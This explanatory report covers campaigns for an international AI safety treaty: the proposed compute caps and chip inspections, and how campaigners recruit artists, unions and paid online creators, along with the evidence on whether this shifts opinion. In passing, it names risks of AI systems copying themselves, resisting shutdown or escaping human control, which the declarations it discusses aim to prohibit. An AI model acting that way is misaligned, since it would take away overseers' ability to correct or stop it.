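# How campaigns for AI safety treaties have worked with artists, filmmakers and online creators, and whether it shifts opinion

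## What the campaigns want and why they turned to cultural figures

An AI safety treaty is a proposed binding agreement between states to limit, pause or ban development of the most advanced AI, with some way to check compliance. No such treaty is in force. Since 2023, and much more since 2025, groups that want one have recruited actors, musicians, filmmakers, writers and YouTubers to put their case to the public. Most of these groups want to stop or delay superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most or all cognitive tasks. Their main reason is existential risk, the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

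Experts disagree about the size of that risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences. In it, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Most respondents put the chance below 10%. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% risk is far higher than states tolerate from nuclear plants.

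### What a treaty would do

Proposals differ in how much they would stop, and when. The Statement on Superintelligence of late 2025 asks for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. PauseAI, a protest movement, wants a worldwide pause on the most capable models now. The Existential Risk Observatory proposes a conditional pause. Developers using more than a set amount of computing power would have to submit to audits, and a network of government AI safety institutes could order a pause if it judged the risk unacceptable.

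A looser idea is a short list of "red lines". The French group CeSIA launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN in September 2025, with more than 200 prominent signatories. It asked governments to agree on such a list by the end of 2026. The list might prohibit handing nuclear launch authority to an AI system, or building systems that copy or improve themselves without human authorisation. The call leaves out the word "extinction". One of its organisers said the word would have kept most heads of state and organisations from signing, and that policymakers found the loss of human control more concrete.

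Most of these plans rely on computing hardware for enforcement. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt. The draft by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is much more detailed. It sets limits in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs while training a model. Developers need no permission below 10²² FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they need approval and have to let inspectors watch. Training above 10²⁴ is banned. This ceiling is low, about a quarter of what it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. People could keep using existing models.

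Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and very few firms can make them. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that TSMC uses. Inspectors could log each new chip as it left the factory. Chips already sold would be harder to track, because states would have to trace them through supply records, electricity use and whistleblowers. States would then have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into monitored buildings. The H100 is a common Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. A new inspectorate would run the checks, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites. It would answer to a council whose first members would be the United States and China, and any member could request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site.

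Limits on chips alone would not hold for long. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. At that rate, a job that needs 16 H100s today would need about a fifth of one after four years (16 ÷ 3⁴). MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so a fifth of one is roughly a home computer. The draft therefore also bans research that advances AI towards superintelligence, with exceptions for narrow uses such as medical diagnosis. It allows sanctions against anyone who goes ahead regardless and, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military strikes.

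In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher and colleagues (2025) called the research ban one of the plan's weak points. Inspectors can interview the key researchers while there are few of them, but two suspicious governments could each divert some chips and a few top scientists to a secret project. Interviews would also stop helping once AI systems did most of the research. Scher and colleagues concede other drawbacks: the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and governments would gain powers they could abuse. They think a race to superintelligence would be worse, but someone who puts the risk of extinction near zero has little reason to accept these drawbacks.

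Campaigners point to older agreements as proof that states can restrict dangerous technologies by treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 limited the spread of nuclear weapons and offered civilian nuclear power in return. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1975, also during the Cold War, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Scher uses these cases only to show that an AI treaty is not absurd, and lists how they differ from AI. Governments own nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build AI. People already saw germ weapons as dangerous when states banned them. Scher also compares the $10 billion market for ozone-destroying chemicals with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion. The comparison is loose, but AI clearly involves more money.

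The Biological Weapons Convention is a weaker precedent than the campaigns' short lists suggest. A reader of the red-lines call pointed out that the convention has poor verification and that the Soviet Union broke it, and an organiser acknowledged the problem. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, answers doubters by noting that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect 25 years after that, so it cannot explain why no one used nuclear weapons in those years.

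Miotti's better argument is that no country gains from building something that could overpower its own security forces. Unlike a nuclear arsenal, which gives its owner an advantage, an uncontrollable superintelligence would threaten its owner as well. But this argument works only on governments that expect the system to be uncontrollable. A government that expects to control it has a strong reason to race to build it. A treaty therefore depends heavily on what leaders, and the people they answer to, believe about AI.

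### The groups

- The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has worked on large-scale risks from technology since 2014. Its president, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, asked every country for licensing of AI systems, criminal liability for executives, and a halt to AI that improves itself.
- ControlAI is a non-profit that Andrea Miotti founded and runs. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, its home page, lists three jobs: inform the public, help people contact their representatives, and brief lawmakers.
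- The Center for AI Safety organised a one-sentence statement on extinction risk in 2023 and is behind Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a pledge that online creators promote.
- PauseAI holds street protests. Holly Elmore, who ran its US arm, organised one in 2023 against Meta's open release of its models and another before the UK's AI summit, according to The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*.
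- MIRI spent many years on the technical problem of controlling advanced AI and now campaigns for a halt. The people who wrote *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, admit that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.
- Torchbearer Community organises volunteers. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture started it in 2025 because, as Torchbearer Community's *Coordination takes a team* puts it, lawmakers need to hear from ordinary citizens as well as technical experts.
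- The Center for Humane Technology made its name criticising social media and has since taken up AI.

FLI, ControlAI, PauseAI and the Center for Humane Technology all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as did the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

### From experts to the public

For about a decade, people worried about advanced AI talked mostly to experts. They wrote papers, took jobs at AI companies and advised officials. That approach peaked in 2023, when hundreds of well-known people signed the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The companies kept developing the technology. Scher and colleagues quote the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on its dangers, and explain the apparent contradiction as a collective action problem in which no company gains by stopping if it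 expects the others to carry on.

By late 2025 campaigners had detailed treaty drafts, but no major government was willing to negotiate one. Scher and colleagues say the political will does not exist, and Miotti says the same about Washington. Humans in Control, a grassroots group founded in January 2026 and now directed by a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, calls political will the main gap but grants that public pressure alone will not produce an agreement. There has been some movement since. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported bills for a ban in the United States and Britain. Aguirre noted that at the UN in September 2026, 22 countries declared that AI must stay under human control, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it.

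ControlAI describes the obstacle as an "awareness gap", meaning that most lawmakers have never heard of superintelligence or its risks. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* describes the group's remedy, which is to inform everyone involved in the democratic process, from legislators to journalists, and ask each to take a public position. ControlAI gives "common knowledge" as its reason for working with creators. Strictly, the term means that people know something and also know that others know it. A legislator who worries privately has little to gain by speaking first, but more to gain if voters and colleagues are plainly worried too. Creators and film stars already have the attention of people who will never read a treaty draft. *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* (artificial superintelligence) gives the cost of ControlAI's plan in its title. The 10% is a guess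 by ControlAI, which is seeking the money.

The movement debated this turn before making it. EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* collects posts from September 2023 on the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, from which the AI safety field drew many of its people. Most of the writers took the danger seriously but disagreed about the remedy. One option did not need the public. Alexander (2023) explained in *Pause For Thought* that a leading company could use its head start for safety work without waiting for any government, although coordination would allow more time.

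Elmore argued that campaigners should appeal to the public. She said that concerned voters give politicians a reason to resist industry lobbying, and that demanding a full pause makes smaller reforms look moderate. If campaigners kept quiet, the companies would explain the issue to the public instead. Her precedents included the suffragists and *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, the novel that helped turn American readers against slavery, though she granted that cause and effect in such cases is hard to prove. She also saw a serious danger that if Donald Trump took up the phrase "pause AI", his opponents might start to hate it overnight.

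Her critics, among them an anonymous researcher at a major AI lab, preferred to keep persuading companies and officials, which they thought was already working. They expected public pressure to make companies focus on looking safe, because the most useful safety research is technical and hard to explain. Governments might also choose measures for appearance, they thought, citing bans on plastic straws. They wanted a pause that would start only when tests found a dangerous ability, and doubted that a mass campaign could convey such a qualified demand. They also expected publicity to make the subject controversial, and legislatures often deadlock on controversial subjects.

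Both sides were reasoning largely from analogy. The outreach about AI went ahead although nobody in 2023 had much evidence on whether it changes minds, or on what follows when it does.

### From an audience to a treaty

For a film or video to help bring about a treaty, it normally has to reach people, hold their attention, convince them, make them rank the issue higher than before, and lead some of them to act, and governments then have to respond. Some people are lost at each step, and the losses compound. In an invented example, if a video gets 10 million views, one viewer in four watches it through, one in twenty of those changes their mind, and one in a hundred of the persuaded writes to a lawmaker, the result is 1,250 letters.

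Reach is the number of people or views a work gets. Reach alone doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind, since everyone who watched a video with a million views may have already agreed with it.

Beliefs can change in several ways. Narrative persuasion is a change in belief or attitude caused by a story, often because the audience becomes absorbed in it. Psychologists call this absorption "transportation". For example, someone might leave a thriller about a rogue computer more nervous about real computers. An endorsement effect is the change that follows when a known person backs a cause, product or candidate, as when a fan signs a petition because a favourite singer did. A fear appeal presents a threat to make people act against it. A familiar example is the use of pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets.

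Salience is how important people think an issue is compared with others, regardless of which side they take. A voter can favour a ban on superintelligence and still choose a candidate based on food prices.

Self-selection can bias the evidence at almost any stage. People who choose to watch a film or sign a petition already differ from those who do not, so a festival audience that leaves a documentary worried about AI may have arrived worried. Researchers can avoid this problem by running experiments that randomly assign what people see.

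| Link | Evidence that bears on it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | View counts, ticket sales, subscriber numbers | Counts the same person many times; often comes from the campaign itself |
| Attention | Viewing time, tests of what people remember | Campaigns seldom publish it |
| Belief | Randomised experiments; surveys before and after a film | Experiments force attention and rarely follow people for long; film surveys suffer from self-selection |
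| Salience | Repeated polls that ask people to rank issues | News about AI moves the answers too |
| Action | Letters, donations, volunteer sign-ups | Those who act may have needed no persuading |
| Government response | Voting records, archives, historical cases | Few cases, each with many causes |

Some works skip most of these steps. A film can impress a head of government, or a celebrity can get a campaigner a meeting with a minister, and policy may then change even if public opinion does not. Polls and experiments on ordinary viewers would miss this. Only the historical record can show it, and it is hard to distinguish what persuaded an official from what the official later preferred to remember.

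## Actors, musicians and artists' unions as signatories and allies

A famous person gives up very little by signing a public statement, and the campaign gains a name that newspapers will print. FLI has gathered artists' names on two documents, one about superintelligence alone and one about AI in general. Several of these artists also belong to campaigns of their own, which ask AI companies to get artists' consent, pay them and protect their jobs.

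### The Statement on Superintelligence

FLI released the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025, though the press release is now dated March 2026. The signatories of the 30-word statement call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". They would lift it only once scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. They do not mention a treaty or say who would enforce the ban or how anyone would measure consensus.

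Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, told the press that superintelligence would have to beat humans at most cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, the page where people sign, has a stricter threshold: AI that does "significantly" better than every human on "essentially all" such tasks. Its short introduction lists the concerns behind the proposed prohibition, including economic obsolescence, lost civil liberties and human extinction.

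People disagreed about what the sentence commits signatories to. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said it only proposed requiring adequate safety measures and was not a ban or moratorium "in the usual sense". The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, read it as opposing any action with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. He valued it for creating common knowledge, even without a concrete policy. FLI likewise says it wants people to know how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Loose wording helps with that because more people can sign, but governments could not negotiate from it.

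The artists on the list include the actors Stephen Fry, Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Natasha Lyonne, the musicians will.i.am, Kate Bush and Grimes, and Daniel Kwan, who co-directed *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed, as did Prince Harry and Meghan, and people who rarely agree, such as Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

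Most of the known growth in signatures came in the first ten days. TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Calls to Stop AI Superintelligence Development* counted about 1,500, and The Daily Beast more than 2,000. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported over 15,000 on launch day, and thezvi counted 32,214 soon afterwards. FLI's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* reported almost 65,000 by the end of the month. In July 2026 the signing page showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by Ekō, an online campaign group. By that count, growth had almost stopped, but FLI's index of its open letters lists 134,015 signatures for the same statement. The two totals may date from different months, so it is unclear whether growth stalled or the number of signatures doubled.

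For every name it publishes, FLI checks the email address, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review the entry. It marks a name as verified only if it has contacted the person or found a public declaration of support. The famous names are therefore the best verified part of the list, while the large total mostly measures how many people were willing to fill in the form.

Reporters led with the famous names. TheWrap, which covers the entertainment business, focused on Gordon-Levitt, identified Grimes as Elon Musk's former partner, and mentioned the AI thriller that Gordon-Levitt was about to direct. Transformer, which disclosed that FLI is a donor to its publisher, ran the headline "Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban". The Daily Beast described a mix of AI "godfathers", royals, politicians and television personalities, and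 mentioned extinction near the top of its article. In its newsletter, FLI listed coverage by the Associated Press, Fox, CNBC, CBS, the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post*.

The artists almost certainly account for the coverage in the entertainment press, which has little reason to report a statement by computer scientists. It is harder to tell how much of the other coverage was due to them, because a prince, a former White House strategist and several Nobel laureates also signed. Coverage also does not guarantee results. FLI's 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause on advanced AI research made headlines too, but The Decoder noted that the industry did not slow down. The White House was already hostile to the new statement's message when it came out. Transformer reported that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had recently dismissed existential risk from AI.

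The list is weak evidence about opinion. It shows that certain people will publicly support a ban, which is useful to a politician who wonders how isolated they would be in doing the same. Because people chose whether to sign, it cannot show that anyone changed their mind. Gordon-Levitt urged people to sign in a video on X, but FLI's total does not separate the people he brought in from the rest. The only group it counts separately is Ekō's 5,000. Measuring the video's effect on his followers' views would have required surveying them before and after, or running an experiment like those on other celebrity endorsements.

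### Why the artists signed

Stephen Fry gave FLI's own reason, calling superintelligence an "unknowable and highly risky goal" that would produce "a power that we could neither understand nor control". In the same press release, Aguirre, speaking for FLI, objected that companies are racing to build AI "designed to replace people", which could be another reason for an artist to sign.

Gordon-Levitt's reasons only partly overlap with FLI's. In his video he asked why companies could not build one tool to help cure diseases and another for national security, which is the distinction FLI draws between controllable tools and superintelligence. He said the companies are instead building superintelligence for money, and that by this they mean a product that will imitate a person, "seduce your kids", turn everyone into "slop junkies" and make it hard to tell true from false.

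A chatbot can flatter teenagers and sell advertising without being a superintelligence by FLI's definition, since it doesn't have to outperform all humans at anything. Several companies already run such products. A laboratory could also build a superintelligence purely for medical research, with no advertising or pretence of friendship, and people who fear losing control of AI would object just as much. Someone persuaded by Gordon-Levitt's video might support strict rules for chatbots and believe those rules had dealt with the problem.

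Joseph Gordon-Levitt has since made his emphasis clearer. In October 2026 he gave a video interview on his way to the United Nations, which has made him its advocate for human-centric digital governance. According to Ray (2026), in *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Sounds the Alarm on AI Models*, he began by telling people not to listen to an actor, and said they should read Russell's book *Human Compatible* and look up Bengio. He also said "We shouldn't be scared of an AI", and that the proper concern was the people building it. This is an odd thing to say while recommending *Human Compatible*, which is largely about how humans could keep control of machines more capable than themselves. Tom's Guide's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt warns the real AI threat isn't killer robots* described him as worried about who gets to control AI.

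He is still not a moderate. At a dinner a month earlier, he said that the law ought to shut AI companies down because of how they operate (Dodds, 2026, *'The Law Should Be Shutting Them Down'*). That goes further than the Statement, which would let the companies keep selling what they already have. But he objects to the companies' conduct, which they could change, whereas campaigners for a treaty think that even a scrupulous company should not build superintelligence yet.

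### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

On 4 March 2026 FLI and a coalition of religious, conservative, progressive and labour groups published the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Hardin (2026) reports in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* that they wrote it in a series of workshops and approved the final text in New Orleans. The declaration has 33 principles under five headings, and one of them repeats the Statement's demand almost word for word, with the same two conditions for lifting the ban.

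The other 32 principles cover a much wider range of subjects. Under them, powerful systems should have an off switch, and nobody should build AI that copies itself or resists shutdown. Companies should label AI-generated content and test chatbots for harm to mental health before release, as drug makers test drugs. AI should never become a legal person. Executives should face criminal penalties for prohibited systems aimed at children and for catastrophic harm. Others deal with monopolies, family bonds, addiction and religious liberty.

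The preamble to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* describes a "race to replace" humans, first as "creators, counselors, caregivers and companions" and then in most jobs. The declaration does not call for a treaty or use the word "extinction", which the earlier red-lines call also left out.

With this wording, SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders could endorse the declaration for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. By December 2026, 908 individuals and 313 organisations had signed. However, because the declaration has 33 principles, a signature is weak evidence of support for any one of them. An actor who dismisses warnings of extinction could sign to support labels on synthetic content, and a pastor could sign because of the passage on faith communities.

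Despite their breadth, the principles don't cover copyright or payment for creative work that companies use in training, where artists might have expected help. The nearest provision is a right to delete personal data from training sets. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the largest American federation of unions, endorsed only the "spirit" of the principles. Its attached supplement, which does not mention superintelligence, affirmed the five headings and added eight policies, including copyright protection, stronger collective bargaining, and a role for workers in AI research.

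### What artists ask for on their own behalf

Two months before the declaration, artists had started campaigns that put those missing demands first. Gordon-Levitt announced the Creators Coalition on AI on 16 December 2025. PetaPixel's *Creators Coalition Will Face Down the Threat From Generative AI* (2026) counted 18 founders from film, television and media and more than 500 initial signatories. Kwan was the driving force, and the other founders include Lyonne, the producer Jonathan Wang and the screenwriter David Goyer. The Decoder's *Oscar winners and Hollywood A-listers launch coalition to set AI rules* listed Natalie Portman, Cate Blanchett and Paul McCartney among the supporters.

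The coalition has four aims:

- transparency, consent and compensation when companies use creative work and data
- protection for jobs, and plans for workers who lose them
- safeguards against deepfakes and other misuse
- keeping humans at the centre of creative work

The founders of the Creators Coalition on AI took care not to sound like opponents of the technology. They wrote on their website that "this is not a full rejection of AI", as quoted in downthetubes' *Creators Coalition on AI gathers steam*. They said the divide was between people who want to deploy AI fast and people who want to do it right. In HitRecord's *Announcing the Creators' Coalition on AI*, Gordon-Levitt said the threat came from the companies' "unethical business practices" and called the technology itself exciting.

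He and Kwan explained their thinking a month later in a recorded conversation, HitRecord's *The AI debate is fracturing the creator community*. Asked why the coalition did not demand a full ban on generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound or video), Kwan answered that the technology had already arrived. He said people would carry on with it underground if it were banned, and that "full-on bans never work on any technology". Anyone who asked for a ban, he said, would "get laughed out of the rooms" where decisions are made, and he wanted to keep those rooms open to voice actors, animators and visual effects artists.

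Kwan had signed a call for a ban on superintelligence three months earlier. The two positions are compatible if he distinguishes generative AI, which already exists, from superintelligence, which does not. A state can more easily stop people from building something than take it away from them. But if bans never work on any technology, as he put it, a superintelligence treaty would fail too. Campaigners would cite the Montreal Protocol as a ban that worked.

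The two founders also disagreed on matters a treaty depends on. Kwan wanted to slow down, but Gordon-Levitt said he bristled at the idea and thought builders could go fast if they steered. Kwan described an arms race between companies and nations, and hoped that people in many countries would press their leaders until "global coordination" became possible. This was the closest the conversation came to discussing a treaty. Gordon-Levitt called the international race "a bit of sleight of hand", an excuse for businesses to make money. If he is right, the US could restrain its own companies without waiting for China, and the main argument for an international agreement is much weaker.

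The Human Artistry Campaign, an alliance of creators, unions and industry groups, has a narrower target. On 22 January 2026 it launched "Stealing Isn't Innovation" against AI companies that train on creative work without permission. *Human Artistry Campaign* (script.ie, 2026) described planned newspaper and online advertisements, including a full spread in the *New York Times*. Digital Watch's *Hollywood figures back anti-AI campaign* reported that more than 800 people signed. The signatories included the bands REM and MGMT and, according to the Authors Guild, the novelists Jodi Picoult, George Saunders and Jonathan Franzen.

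The campaign wants AI companies to license creators' work. IPWatchdog's *Creators Launch Campaign to Counter Big Tech's Alleged AI Copyright Theft* (2026) summarised its argument that a licensing market is workable because some AI companies have already signed deals, and that the rest should join it. The campaign differs most sharply from FLI's in saying that "we can have advanced, rapidly developing AI and ensure creators' rights are respected" (quoted in Complete Music Update, 2026).

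| Demand | Statement on Superintelligence | Pro-Human AI Declaration | Creators Coalition on AI | Stealing Isn't Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | Yes, the only demand | Yes, one principle of 33 | No | No; accepts rapid development |
| International treaty | No | No | No, though Kwan hopes for global coordination | No |
| Consent before training on creative work | No | Only a right to delete personal data | Yes | Yes |
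| Pay for that work | No | No | Yes | Yes, through licences |
| Protection of jobs | No; names obsolescence as a worry | Shared prosperity and a democratic say over changes to work | Yes, with help for displaced workers | Only indirectly, through licences |

Artists also disagree among themselves about consent and pay. Kwan pointed out that studios own the copyright in most of his films, so payments to copyright holders might never reach a costume designer or a lighting technician. Critics of the Human Artistry Campaign raised the position of independent artists. IPWatchdog's *A Response to Opposition of the 'Stealing Isn't Innovation' Campaign* (2026) replied that without a licence requirement those artists would have nothing to bargain with. Lyonne helps run a company that builds AI models from licensed material, and Kwan defended her place among the founders. Some artists like the tools,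 and Creative Commons published an open letter from more than 70 who use generative AI in their work. Rushfield (2026), who took part in the talks, reported in *First Look* that a further Hollywood group, which the producer Kathleen Kennedy had convened in private, came out for "human-controlled AI" in August 2026.

### Whether the two causes help each other

Some AI safety advocates justify an alliance with artists' unions by comparing it to a campaign against a coal plant. Local residents oppose the plant because it will spoil their view, and environmentalists because of its carbon emissions. Moving the plant elsewhere would satisfy only the residents. The advocates argue that it still makes sense for the environmentalists to help, because every lawsuit adds cost and delay, new sites are hard to find, and a few residents may come to care about the climate.

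Artists are valuable allies for treaty campaigners partly because they can already sue and bargain under existing copyright and labour law, while treaty negotiations have yet to begin. They are also numerous and organised. The British Copyright Council counted more than 31,000 creators and organisations behind composer Ed Newton-Rex's one-sentence statement against unlicensed AI training. Some people move between concern about copyright and concern about AI safety, or at least hold both. Kate Bush, for example, signed FLI's statement and took part in a musicians' copyright protest.

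*Artists can help us fight AI's existential threats*, an April 2026 ArtsHub essay by the Australian writer Nanci Nott, begins with lost commissions and stolen work, then argues that the trouble extends beyond copyright to companies pursuing superintelligence without adequate safeguards. Nott recommends Torchbearer Community and the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and suggests that musicians, playwrights and visual artists make work about the danger. Yet she demands only transparency about AI-generated content, regulation of training, ethical practice by developers and stronger copyright. The Creators Coalition already wants these things. The essay also makes some loose claims, such as that AI "created bioweapons" in 2025, which could put off careful readers.

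The case against the alliance is that AI companies can settle with artists and keep building AI. Gordon-Levitt, for example, would like Google to trace which YouTube videos contributed to each piece of AI output and share the revenue with their makers. He thinks this would be hard but fair, and he may well be right, but artists would then earn more as Google sold more AI. Disney has already gone from complaint to partnership. The Motion Picture Association had demanded that OpenAI curb the use of copyrighted films and characters in its video generator, Sora 2, and a couple of months later Disney licensed its characters to OpenAI as part of a $1 billion investment deal.

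Kwan foresees something similar. He expects executives to solve the copyright problem with or without his coalition, because it affects their profits. Then everyone will declare AI ethical, he said, and the "energy and leverage and power will suddenly dissipate". He therefore insists on pressing for jobs, protection from deepfakes and human creativity at the same time, though he admits this is too much for one group. His fear is about artists' other demands, but it applies more strongly to superintelligence, which is not among the coalition's aims.

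SAG-AFTRA's record since the declaration supports this. The union had long used the language of existential risk to describe a threat to its members' work. In a statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's AI working group, it called AI tools "an existential threat to our livelihood and art", and in the same sentence an opportunity to improve what its members do. Later in March 2026 it praised the Trump administration's policy framework on AI, on the grounds that performances, voices and likenesses "are not raw material to be used without consent" (TheWrap, *SAG-AFTRA 'Strongly Supports' Trump's AI Policy Framework, Says Members 'Deserve Protection'*). In the same framework, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws it considers burdensome (Law360, *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*, 2026). Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, objected in its *Statement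 on New White House Legislative Recommendations on AI* (2026) that this would stop states from enforcing AI safety laws. FLI had welcomed one such law in California in October 2025.

The union then won much of what it wanted through bargaining, without a strike. Under its 2026 contract, producers must show "significant additional value" before they use an AI performer in place of a live actor, RedShark News reported. Studios also need consent, and have to pay, for digital replicas of real performers, according to America's Work Force Union Podcast's *SAG-AFTRA's Duncan Crabtree-Ireland on AI Protections and Pension Merger*. These terms are a real gain for actors, but they don't limit how capable an AI system may become.

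FLI won these allies while keeping its full demand for a ban on superintelligence in the declaration. But the unions have focused their own bargaining and lobbying on consent, pay and jobs. SAG-AFTRA's top priority for an AI bill would probably be protecting voices and likenesses.

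## Paying and recruiting online creators

Online creators make videos, podcasts or posts for their own audiences. Unlike actors and their unions, most did not come to the AI debate with demands of their own, and campaigns can pay them. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported in April 2026 that campaigns have mostly approached science educators and people who already post about AI. Those approached include the hosts of Veritasium, a YouTube science channel with more than 20 million subscribers, and Catherine Goetze, who shares tips on TikTok about using AI.

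### Sponsored videos

A campaign group sponsors a video by paying a creator to make it or to include the group's message in it. ControlAI buys sponsored videos because they reach far more people than its own YouTube channel. By its own figures, all the videos on that channel together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and the first months of 2026. A single paid collaboration in 2025 drew 1.6 million views, and an episode of Hank Green's science channel, SciShow, that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million, each roughly 200 times the total for ControlAI's channel.

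ControlAI's channel is a weak comparison, though, because SciShow has more than eight million subscribers, and most of the people who watched the AI episode would probably have watched whatever SciShow released that week. ControlAI was paying to reach an existing audience. This is useful to a campaign because anyone who looks for ControlAI's own videos probably agrees with them already. SciShow's viewers came for science, so more of them were presumably undecided or had never thought about the subject.

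Some sponsors shape the content more than others. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, co-wrote the script for Rational Animations' *What if AI just keeps getting smarter?* with one of the animation channel's writers. They adapted it from *The Compendium*, a long online case for taking extinction risk seriously, and ControlAI gave several rounds of comments, so the video is close to being ControlAI's own film. It follows AI from today's chatbots to systems far more capable than all of humanity, and argues that these would probably threaten human survival. Other videos backed by campaign groups avoid the direst forecasts. Some explain how researchers measure AI progress, or show existing systems behaving unexpectedly.

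### Grants and training

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives grants to creators through its Digital Media Accelerator. It invites applications from people who already have a following or who have a strong idea for reaching a new audience. Suitable subjects include the difficulty of controlling advanced AI, systems that pursue the wrong goals, and the concentration of power in big technology companies. A creator who never thinks about extinction could therefore take a grant to cover the concentration of power. By April 2026 FLI had funded 30 projects, and it planned to spend $100,000 a month.

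The Frame Fellowship trains online creators. Its co-founder Austin Chen works at Manifund, a platform that funds AI safety projects, many of them videos. The original call for applicants, *The Frame Fellowship*, offered eight weeks in San Francisco with flights, housing, meals, a stipend and production money. During the program, 60% of what fellows published had to be about AI's effects on society, and a video about automation at work counted as much as one about catastrophe. One fellow, Janet Oganah, posts mainly about AI and jobs. About 70% of her audience are women, many of them in East Africa or the African diaspora, and she said they might not otherwise hear from the AI safety community.

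Chen's co-founder published the results in *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*. More than 150 people applied, and 11 took part from January to March 2026. They made over 260 pieces of content, which reached an estimated seven million views, or about 27,000 each. Many of the fellows grew their audience two- to twelvefold, but some started small, including one with about 6,000 followers. Six in ten went on to receive money or contracts from FLI, ControlAI and similar groups. The co-founder was raising funds for a second round at the time, and so had a reason to choose favourable figures.

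One lesson in the same post is to "optimize for inputs, not outcomes", which means making more videos, testing more ideas and getting feedback faster. This is sensible advice for someone learning to make YouTube videos, but a programme that follows it will have a good record of how many videos its fellows made and know little about how they affected viewers.

At the closing event in Berkeley, Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who founded the research group Palisade Research, told the fellows to drop terms such as "mesa-optimizers" because the public doesn't know what they mean. He had practised talking to strangers in bars, airports and Ubers, and found that they wanted to hear more once he told them "I think we might all die".

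A second cohort of 14 fellows ran for ten weeks from 7 September 2026. Frame Fellowship's *Meet the Fellows* introduced a former CNBC correspondent, a reality-television producer and a video journalist who had worked for the BBC and CNN. This time Frame placed several fellows inside organisations. One went to Humans in Control to help build its grassroots movement, and another went to the Center for AI Safety to turn research into content for the public. Those two are closer to campaign staff than to independent creators.

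### The Team Human pledge

The Center for AI Safety recruited much better-known people by asking them to sign a pledge. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) announced the launch of Team Human in the Center's newsletter on 13 October 2026. Team Human's pledge page, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, was online by 4 October. Signatories declare that AI is "moving faster than our ability to control it" and call for "a global slowdown through international agreements".

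That is closer to a treaty than anything in FLI's two documents. Under a more specific plan further down the page, governments would track the specialised chips that advanced AI needs, the United States and China would slow down together, and an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency would check on them. The Center also endorses FLI's demand that nobody build smarter-than-human AI until scientists and the public agree. This demand is in the explanation, not the pledge, so a creator who signed has publicly asked for a slowdown but not necessarily a ban.

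Team Human advertises creators with more than 300 million subscribers between them. Four channels account for about half of that total: Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer who makes science videos (83.1 million), the animated science channel Kurzgesagt (25.6 million), the family entertainer Rebecca Zamolo (23.3 million) and the gaming YouTuber Preston (17.9 million). The total counts subscriptions, so a viewer who follows three of these channels is counted three times, and it can include children too young to vote. Subscribers also don't watch every video. The SciShow episode drew fewer than a quarter as many views as the channel has subscribers, and a creator can sign the pledge without ever making a video about it.

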